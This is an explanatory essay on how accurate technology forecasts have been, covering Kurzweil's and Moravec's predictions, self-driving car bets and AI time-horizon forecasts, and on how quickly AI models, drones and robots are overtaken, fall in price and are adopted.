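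His narrower forecasts were more accurate. In 2003 he expected that within ten years, robot vacuum cleaners that learn their way around a home would sell at consumer prices. In 2010 Neato Robotics began selling one that mapped rooms with a laser.

Moravec's 2004 review of his own forecasts deals mostly with hardware dates. In 1974 he thought the brain performed a trillion operations a second, and that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach that speed in ten years, for a few billion dollars, by linking a million of Intel's new single-chip computers. By the end of the 1970s he saw that nobody would pay for this. He then expected a supercomputer to reach that speed in about 20 years if people worked as hard at it as the weapons laboratories did. One of those laboratories, Sandia National Laboratories, built ASCI Red, which passed a trillion operations a second in late 1996.

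In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and reached ten trillion calculations per second, Moravec's 1988 estimate for the human brain. No human-level robot followed. Moravec noted that roboticists had no access to such computers. The hardware had arrived about when he expected, but his estimate of what a robot needed kept rising and had by then reached 100 trillion.

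### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil published predictions for 2009, 2019 and 2029 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), assuming that electronics would keep getting exponentially cheaper and smaller. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he judged 115 of his 147 predictions for 2009 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong.

For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studies AI forecasts, divided the same material into 172 statements. Nine volunteers rated them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, gave harsher ratings. Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results.

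| Raters | Year predicted | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86 percent | 2 percent, with 12 percent partly correct |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42 percent | 46 percent |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30 percent | 57 percent |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24 percent | 67 percent |

Part of the gap comes from how Kurzweil treats predictions that come true late. He predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 million billion operations a second by 2009. A critic called this laughably wrong, and Kurzweil answered that it was off by a few years, since IBM was building such a machine for 2012. Both were describing the same error. In late 2010 the fastest computer in the world had about an eighth of the predicted speed, a shortfall that takes only three years to close when hardware speed doubles every year. IBM's Sequoia did reach the predicted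 peak speed in 2012, just inside Mullins's leeway for a ten-year forecast.

Kurzweil is harder to defend when he stretches the meaning of words. He predicted that people would commonly wear computers embedded in clothing and jewelry, and he marked this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped music players to their sleeves. His illustration was a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. To get close to a dozen, he counted the printer on a desk, and he expected to pass that number soon by counting each processor core as a separate computer. A volunteer who read these predictions in the ordinary way would have marked them false.

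The volunteers may also have made mistakes. One reader of Armstrong's results suggested that they did not know how widely some new products were already used, which would have made their scores for Kurzweil too low. But the two groups of volunteers differed by only about 12 points, while the score Kurzweil gave himself is 44 points above the more generous group's.

Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were less accurate, even for hardware. He expected a computer costing about $6,000 in 2019 dollars to perform 20 million billion calculations a second. Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) compared this with an Apple iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and performed 11 trillion, about 1,800 times fewer. Even if price-performance doubled every 1.7 years, as it recently has for AI chips, that gap would take 18 years to close.

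Five of the statements were simply false according to every volunteer who rated them in 2020, all of them about virtual reality or lifelike three-dimensional calls. The volunteers gave their highest ratings to predictions that society would still have an underclass, and that people would use strong encryption while databases recorded nearly everything they did.

### Human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil has long predicted that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a judge talks to a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor made a $20,000 bet on it, with the money going to a charity of the winner's choice. Kurzweil has argued that if a machine passed in 2033, he would lose the bet but his vision would still be "essentially correct". Under Mullins's rule, the prediction would also count as correct, because a 27-year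 forecast gets about eight years of leeway.

The 2029 date looked extreme in 2002 but looks reasonable now. AI systems write software and prove theorems, and if its trends hold, METR's time horizon at a 50 percent success rate will reach a month of human work in 2027 or 2028. The trends in robots give much less support for 2029 if "human-level" includes what people do with their hands.

Even if Kurzweil's date turns out to be right, it will not vindicate his reasoning. He expected cheap computers to match the brain and scientists to learn the brain's methods by scanning it. Cheap computers fell far short of what his formula predicted, and developers made capable AI by training large networks on machines that cost billions of dollars.

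Kurzweil (2002), in *Where will technology lead us?*, also used this kind of trend to predict that in 2029 billions of robots the size of blood cells would be travelling through people's brains and exchanging signals with their neurons. As of 2026, nobody is close to building them.

### Congress's goal for unmanned vehicles

The *Floyd D. Spence National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2001* (2000) set a goal for a third of the US armed forces' ground combat vehicles to operate without crews by 2015. DARPA held its desert races for driverless vehicles partly to help meet this goal. The goal gave planners a date and a number, but it was not quite a forecast, since legislators may aim high on purpose.

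The armed forces met almost none of this target. In 2015 they owned thousands of small robots for scouting and bomb disposal, but American tanks and infantry fighting vehicles still carried crews.

The forecast of the same technology counts as successful by another standard. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) covers 81 forecasts about ground warfare, most of them for 2020, from five authors or groups writing in the 1990s. One was an Army intelligence officer who had written a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts. They counted a technology as having arrived if any advanced country had built and tested a working system, a company was selling one, or an army was using one, even as an experiment.

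One of the 81 forecasts was that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned. Of the eight scientists whose scores the paper prints, six gave it full marks, one gave it 0.7 and one gave it zero. Kott and Perconti deliberately judged forecasts by whether engineers could build the equipment, because armies often wait for a war before they buy new equipment in quantity. Congress's goal also required the Army to buy thousands of unmanned tanks.

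The forecasts of the 1990s did well overall. Those about collecting and processing information were much more accurate than those about physical effects, and the difference was statistically significant.

### The 2010 bet on self-driving cars

In November 2010, a month after Google announced its driverless cars, Timothy Lee made a $500 bet about them with his friend Ryan Avent and published the terms in *A Bet* (2010). Avent would win if, on his daughter's 16th birthday in 2026, a person without a license could get into a commercially available self-driving car in Washington, take a nap and wake up in Philadelphia. Nobody could help to guide the car, from inside or remotely.

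Lee expected the engineering to take a long time because the cars of 2010 relied on a human driver to take over in difficult situations. A car sold to the public would also have to survive careless owners and detect and recover from its own failures. He expected legal delays after that, because juries would award more against a rich manufacturer than against an ordinary driver, and regulators would be blamed for deaths the cars caused but not for deaths the cars could have prevented. He thought 16 years might be enough to solve either problem alone, but that politicians would not seriously debate the law until the cars were nearly as safe as human drivers.

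The bet came due in March 2026, and Lee won. But he had doubted that consumers would get self-driving cars before the 2030s, and guessed that the cars would appear first in a country like China or Singapore. Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public near Phoenix in 2020. If the two friends had bet on a ride across Phoenix and allowed remote help, Avent would have won years before the deadline.

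Self-driving cars still sometimes need remote help from people. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes a power cut in December 2025 that put traffic lights out across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals, but some stopped to ask a person to confirm what to do. The requests came faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked intersections. Brooks's yearly scoring has a separate category for cases like this, where a promised technology seems to have arrived but people are still helping behind the scenes.

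Companies were more optimistic than Lee. In May 2018, Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 minivans for its driverless fleet (Lee, 2025, *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*). Brooks estimated that Waymo had perhaps 1,000 cars on the road during the power cut.

Another bet, described in Coding Horror's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, is still open. The programmers Jeff Atwood and John Carmack have bet $10,000 on whether passengers in major cities will be able to use fully autonomous cars by January 1, 2030. Carmack bet that they will. For him to win, the cars must handle every driving task in all conditions short of a natural disaster or an emergency. A taxi service that works only in certain cities would not be enough.

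### AI forecasts that were too slow

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the time horizon of AI agents at the end of the year, meaning the length of software task they could complete half the time. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. The best model then measured, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours by December, and she added a few hours because progress might have sped up.

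In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra wrote that her forecast for the year now seemed much too conservative. In February METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which, measured in doublings, was already more than half the growth she had expected for the whole year. That estimate was very uncertain, so she relied on other evidence. METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months, though the results were imperfect.

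She raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours. If the time horizon starts at 12 hours in February and doubles every 131 days, it reaches about 70 hours by the end of December. If it doubles every 89 days, it reaches about 160. METR no longer has enough long tasks to measure horizons in this range, so it may never be possible to score either forecast exactly.

Cotra had made the same kind of error before, extending a measured trend only for progress to be faster than the trend. Her 2020 biological anchors report put the median date for transformative AI at 2052, partly because she assumed that algorithms would improve much more slowly than they did.

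Malo and colleagues' projection of METR's trend also turned out too slow. People who distrusted the trends did no better. In January 2025, Lee thought the mood in AI resembled that of the self-driving industry in 2018, just before its long delays. By his later figures, the time horizon of the best models rose from 40 minutes for o1, released in December 2024, to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, an 18-fold increase in 14 months.

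Lee may also have been too cautious about Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many academic subjects. The best model scored 13.4 percent when the test came out in early 2025 and 44.7 percent in April 2026. Lee wrote that April that models would perhaps begin to reach the test's ceiling in a year or two. In November Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. That model used tools, which may account for some of the gain.

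Some much older forecasts were also too slow. In the 1980s Kurzweil expected a computer to beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did it in 1997. Levy and Murnane's 2004 example of driving in traffic was out of date within six years.

### Studies of many forecasts

In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) checked 100 predictions that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80 percent of the predictions about computers and communication had come true, compared with half or fewer in every other field. Albright asked whether steady trends such as Moore's law made computing easier to predict.

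*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened close to the predicted date, using the same 30 percent rule as Mullins. Kott and Perconti report the success rates in that study as 38 to 39 percent for forecasts of up to ten years and 14 percent for longer ones. The forecasters Kott and Perconti assessed scored far higher over 20 years or more, but much of the difference comes from the scoring rules. Kott and Perconti would count a weapon that appeared ten years early as a success, while Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure.

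Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Mullins, who checked 435 forecasts of ten years or more on subjects from farming to space travel, also found that trend analysis beat expert opinion. These findings support using trends like Moore's law to predict when events will happen. In both studies, events came early about as often as they came late, so neither found that forecasters were generally too optimistic.

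Mullins differed from Fye and colleagues on one point, finding that forecasts made more than 20 years ahead were no less accurate than those made ten years ahead. The 30 percent rule may partly explain this, because it gives longer forecasts more leeway. Mullins's team could verify only 57 percent of the forecasts it had considered clear enough to check, and those may have been the easier ones.

### Accuracy by type of claim

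Hardware forecasts have been good over about ten years but poor over 20. The supercomputer Kurzweil predicted arrived three years late, while he predicted that desktop computers in 2019 would be more than 1,000 times faster than they were. Singer's predicted billionfold increase in computing power is not due until 2034, but it requires computing power to double even faster than Kurzweil assumed for most of his 20-year forecast.

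Software forecasts have held up better. In 2020, a reader of Armstrong's first assessment thought Kurzweil had done much better on software than on hardware or biology. Speech recognition and live translation had arrived by 2019, as he predicted, though only in the previous few years. Since then, people have more often underestimated AI software.

Robots have learned to find their way around roughly when forecasters expected, but not to do general housework. However, Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and autonomous or robotic technology were more accurate than others, though they could not explain why from their data. The forecasts they collected may have been more modest than Moravec's.

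Forecasts of adoption have been the least accurate here. Congress's combat vehicles and Waymo's minivans both fell far short of the planned numbers. Brooks thinks people wrongly assume that research, publicity, large-scale deployment and economic change all move at the same speed. But one of his own surprises was that SpaceX launched its Falcon 9 rocket far more often than he had foreseen, with the total rising from 46 launches by the start of 2018 to 582 by the start of 2026.

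### Vague wording, selective memory and small samples

How a scorer divides up a text can change the result. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so the passage got half credit even though its prediction about new roads had failed. A forecaster can raise a score without any foresight by adding enough statements that existing technology will still be in use.

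The programmer Dan Luu notes that people, including the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, often repeat the 86 percent score Kurzweil gave his own forecasts. Other futurists who mark their own work report similar success. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, Hines judged 66 percent of his team's forecasts correct and another 22 percent essentially correct. Failures can also be exaggerated. *Self-driving car bets* disputes the common story that everyone was wildly optimistic about driverless cars, and argues that most experts and people in technology had thought them unlikely to be ready by 2023.

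Many of the samples are small. Kott and Perconti cite a study of 18 scenarios for mental health care, of which forecasters got 13 right (72 percent) over 30 years. Someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about one time in 20. Lee's bet is a single case, and its outcome depended on the choice of cities and the ban on remote help. Kurzweil's 147 predictions amount to fewer than 147 separate tests, because many of them depend on the same trend in computing. As one reader of Armstrong's results pointed out, someone could make 1,000 predictions about computer speed for 1,000 consecutive minutes, and nearly all of them would be right or wrong together.

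## How soon working technology is replaced

When Singer compared the Predator and the PackBot to the Model T Ford, he implied that both would soon be outdated. "Outdated" can mean that a better system exists, that the old one is no longer worth buying, or that people have stopped using it. The US Air Force introduced a better drone than the Predator in 2006 but kept flying Predators until 2018. A new AI model takes the lead every few weeks, while many users are still starting to use models that lost the lead long ago.

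### How long an AI model stays ahead

GPT-4 had the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The second-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

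A model that loses the lead may still be almost as good as the new leader. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to about 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro in a little over three years, or about 1.4 points every seven weeks. GPT-5.5's score could plausibly be anywhere from 155 to 166, so measurement error may account for some of the 17 changes in the lead.

### The price of a given ability

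A model stops being worth buying when another does the same work for less. Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of matching an older model's benchmark score fell. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, the price fell 40-fold a year, or by half every 2.3 months. Across six benchmarks and various scores, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The fastest declines were also the most recent, and Epoch AI was unsure that they would last. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks* found similar rates on a programming benchmark, where the cost of a given score halved every one to two and a half months, depending on how the trend was fitted.

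Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which the cost of solving competition mathematics problems fell only about threefold a year on one test, though 24-fold on another. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones. Those appear to be prices for a class of model rather than a fixed ability, so buyers also got better models over that time.

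Customers who always want the best model save much less. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the recent progress on benchmarks required more expensive models. A company's bill can therefore rise even while the price of any particular ability falls sharply.

### How soon open models catch up

Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up the trained network, so anyone can download and run it. Once an open model matches a closed one, customers can get the same ability without paying the closed model's developer. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

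*How far behind are open models* finds a longer delay. It covers 17 benchmarks and counts the months between the first closed model to reach a given score and the first open one. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions. Some developers may have trained on the public questions, deliberately or not, which would make their models look better than they are. The estimate of 8 to 10 months may be too high, because testers often run open models through outside companies whose service can make the models perform worse. In cybersecurity, the delay was 6 to 7 months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models within a year.

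An inferior model can still be the better choice. One reader of the open-model comparison had access to Claude Opus 4.6 but sometimes wrote software with a much smaller open model. The smaller model needed close supervision, which helped the reader keep understanding the code.

### How quickly benchmarks wear out

Tests of AI also go out of date, as MMLU did once every leading model scored near the top. Models had effectively solved GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, 16 months after GPT-3.5's result in December 2022, according to RedMonk (2026). By late 2024 an open model from DeepSeek matched Claude Sonnet's score of about 96 percent.

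Even the much harder Humanity's Last Exam is becoming too easy. When Phan and colleagues introduced the test in January 2025, the best score on the full set of questions was 8 percent. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent with tools. Scores on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture rose from 28 to 80 percent in 10 months.

The useful life of a test depends on how fast models improve and how widely its questions vary in difficulty. Suppose a model has to gain 30 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise its score on a test from 10 to 90 percent. The test would stay useful for almost three years at the average pace of progress since GPT-4, or for less than a year and a half if that pace doubled.

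### How long people keep using old models

Scientists take up new models much more slowly than developers release them. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) examined more than 108,000 papers that cite at least one of 62 language models. She used another model to identify the papers whose researchers had used the model they cited. Use of a typical model rises to a peak, then declines.

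| Year of release | Years until scientific use peaked |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.0 |
| 2020 | 3.4 |
| 2021 | 2.9 |
| 2022 | 2.0 |
| 2023 | 1.5 |

Trišović defines a model's lifespan as the time its use stays above half its peak, and finds that lifespans shrank by 23 percent with each later year of release. At that rate, they would halve about every two years and eight months. The figures for recent models are the least certain. The data end in 2025, so a model from 2023 has only three yearly counts, and the estimate of its decline depends on the curve fitted to them. Scientific papers also take time to appear, so actual use probably peaked earlier than the table suggests.

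Even so, models from 2023 reached their peak in science about a year and a half after release, and by then the lead had changed several times.

Some users hardly update. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked computers on the open internet that run Ollama, a program for using open models on one's own machine. From February to September 2025, the most common version changed with each new release, but after that, old versions dominated. Servers that strangers can reach are probably less well maintained than most, so the pattern may not hold for companies that look after their systems.

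### The Predator and the Reaper

The Predator first deployed, unarmed, to Albania in July 1995, according to Thompson's *Sunsetting the MQ-1 Predator*. The Air Force kept improving it. Airmen fitted missile pylons from helicopters, and crews flew the first armed mission in October 2001. From 2003 they could control it by satellite from anywhere in the world, and from 2004 troops on the ground could watch its video on a portable screen. By the time it retired in March 2018, after almost 23 years, it could do far more than when it first flew over the Balkans.

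The Predator's successor, the Reaper, had arrived 12 years earlier. FlightGlobal's *USAF plans to end MQ-1 Predator operations in 2018* recounts that the Air Force needed every drone it had, and several planned retirement dates for the Predator passed. When it did retire the Predator, it kept the ground control stations to use with the Reaper. In Creech Air Force Base's *Sun setting the MQ-1 Predator*, a Reaper pilot explains that the newer plane carries more, flies twice as fast and can stay over a target longer. Those gains come from a bigger aircraft, not from Moore's law. Computing did contribute something. Singer described Reaper software that could pick out man-made objects and follow footprints.

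Singer counted 28 Reapers in service in 2009. Their maker, General Atomics, had already built a prototype of the next drone, the Avenger, a stealthy jet that could fly twice as fast. Seventeen years later the Air Force still depends on the Reaper.

General Atomics stopped making the Air Force's version of the Reaper drone in 2025. Since the United States began operations against Iran in February 2026, it has lost at least 45 Reapers, about a quarter of the fleet, according to Military Times' *US Air Force speeds Reaper successor timeline after Iran losses* (2026). By May about 135 were left, below the required minimum of 189, yet the Air Force was still flying all 56 of its round-the-clock patrols. Military Times' *Air Force MQ-9 fleet drops to 135 aircraft after Iran combat losses* (2026) explains that engineers had built the Reaper for skies in which nobody could shoot it down. The change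 in enemy was enough to make it a poor choice for some missions, whether or not a better drone existed.

The Air Force responded by trying to buy back old Reapers, and *Heavy losses of MQ-9 Reaper to factor in future plans* (Stassis, 2026) reports proposed legislation to stop their retirement. The Air Force also wants a successor cheap enough to lose. The new aircraft should cost about $10 million without its mission equipment, whereas a Reaper with all its sensors can cost $50 million. To keep the price down, the first versions will use proven technology. The Air Force planned to have 20 ready in fiscal 2031 and may bring that forward by about two years. By then, the Reaper will have been in service for 23 to 25 years.

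### The PackBot

The PackBot reached Afghanistan in 2002 with a camera and an extendable arm. Its owners then added grippers, explosive detectors and other parts, and in one $14 million order the US Army bought software and spare parts to upgrade an older model to a newer one, according to Shephard Media's *iRobot announces $14 million order from the US Army*.

By 2017 the Army had bought more than 7,000 ground robots of many kinds, and decided to replace much of the collection with three common types. According to *How many robots does it take?* (Aylward, 2018), it did so because the old robots were expensive to maintain, often did only one job and ran on proprietary software. A soldier who changed units might also have to learn a different robot from scratch. The new robots use a shared standard, so the Army can swap sensors and software without replacing the machine. In *Army awards first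 wave of enduring ground robotic programs* (Clow, 2017), an Army official explains that the Army cannot afford a completely new system "every time technology advances".

The PackBot was still being sold after that decision. In 2022 its present maker, Teledyne FLIR, delivered 127 new ones to the German Army, according to ASDNews' *Teledyne FLIR Defense Delivering 127 Unmanned Ground Vehicles to German Army* (2022). They were an improved model with a tablet controller, but the basic robot was the same one first used in war 20 years earlier. Teledyne FLIR Defense's *PackBot 510* still advertises an earlier model and reports more than 4,000 deliveries in total.

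### When it pays to wait for a better computer

If computers keep improving, a buyer with a long calculation to run may finish sooner by waiting to buy a faster machine. In a 1999 paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, the University of Arizona astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues worked out when this is true.

1. Suppose that a job would take N months on a computer bought today, and that the speed a fixed sum buys doubles every D months.
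2. After a wait of s months, the same money buys a computer 2^(s/D) times as fast. Counting the wait, the job ends after T = s + N × 2^(−s/D) months.
3. At the start, each month of waiting shortens the calculation by N × ln 2/D months. Waiting helps only if that is more than one month, so N must be larger than D/ln 2.
4. The best wait is the one that makes T smallest: s = (D/ln 2) × ln(N × ln 2/D).

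If D is 18 months, the threshold is 26 months. A job of 41.2 months finishes soonest if it starts after a wait of 12 months. It then takes 26 months and ends after 38, about three months sooner than if it had started at once. For a ten-year job, the best wait is 40 months, and the job ends after 66 months instead of 120.

| What improves | Doubling time | Waiting helps if the job takes more than |
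|---|---|---|
| Computers, as assumed in 1999 | 18 months | 26 months |
| AI chips for the money, 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| Ordinary processors for the money, since 2015 | about 8 years | about 11.5 years |
| AI training on a flat budget, with better chips and methods | 5.5 months | 8 months |

The advice to wait depends on an accurate forecast. *Simulations* (2012) repeats the calculation and warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. If processors improved at the recent rate, someone who waited 40 months to start a job that would take ten years on existing processors would finish after 130 months, ten months later than by starting at once.

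The formula also assumes that the buyer has to keep the first machine until the job is done. A customer who rents computing and can always move to the newest machine should never wait to start. With an 18-month doubling time, that customer would finish the 41.2-month job in less than 25 months. Moving a job to a new system takes work, but the time saved is a strong reason to avoid being tied to one supplier.

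Most importantly, the formula considers only when the job ends and ignores the value of using the machine in the meantime. If the price of a $10,000 computer halves every 18 months, waiting one month saves about $380. A buyer who would gain more than $380 from a month's use should buy now, even though the price will keep falling.

Users also learn things they could not learn by waiting. The Army sent four PackBots fitted with an explosive detector to Iraq for soldiers to try, and the soldiers' reports were good enough for the military to order 120 more. And if costs fall with production, as in Wright's law, a better machine will take longer to arrive when every buyer waits for it.

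### Why adoption lags behind ability

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. More than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms use it. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 percent of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported an effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

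These figures are low for systems that can often finish a day's programming task. One reason is that the systems do better on tests than at work, as METR's comparisons with real software projects suggest. But adoption would lag even if the tests were perfect, because an organization also has to train people, connect the system to its records and check the results, then repeat some of this when it changes models. Trišović points out that scientists face the same work each time they move to a new model, and that poorer laboratories find it hardest to manage. Rapid progress may therefore delay some adoption, since a company that has just finished testing one model already has a better one to consider.

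Large organizations also buy slowly. The German Army bought its PackBots after four years of talks, according to Stronell (2022), although others had used the robot since the early 2000s.

A new employee gradually learns how a company works, and AI models may be worse at this. Epoch AI had models play a complicated board game repeatedly, and in July 2026 it reported little evidence that they improved with experience. If the same is true in an office, the company has to supply the knowledge that an employee would pick up.

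### Buying and regulating technology that changes quickly

The price of a given level of AI ability is likely to fall steeply. If it fell 40-fold in a year, a company that spends $10,000 a month on work at GPT-4's level would then pay $250 for the same work. A long contract at a fixed price would forfeit most of that saving, so it makes more sense to pay by the month and keep a set of the company's own tasks for testing each new model. A robot may stay in service for 20 years, so spare parts, training and compatibility with new sensors and software matter more to its buyer.

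Regulators have to deal with both timescales. Singer (2010), in *We, Robot*, complained that institutions were struggling to keep up with exponential change, giving the example of applying the Geneva Conventions to Reaper strikes. But the Reaper has now been in service for 20 years, long enough to write rules for it. A law that named today's best language model would not cover the new leader within weeks. A limit on training compute lasts longer but weakens every year as methods improve. A threshold of 10^26 operations would already exclude most of the Claude models of 2026. Rules based on what a system can do would last longer, though regulators would have to keep replacing the tests.

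Open models catch up with a dangerous ability perhaps four to ten months after it first appears in a closed model, which gives governments and companies some time to prepare. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Anyone slow to install updates stays exposed to such attacks for longer.
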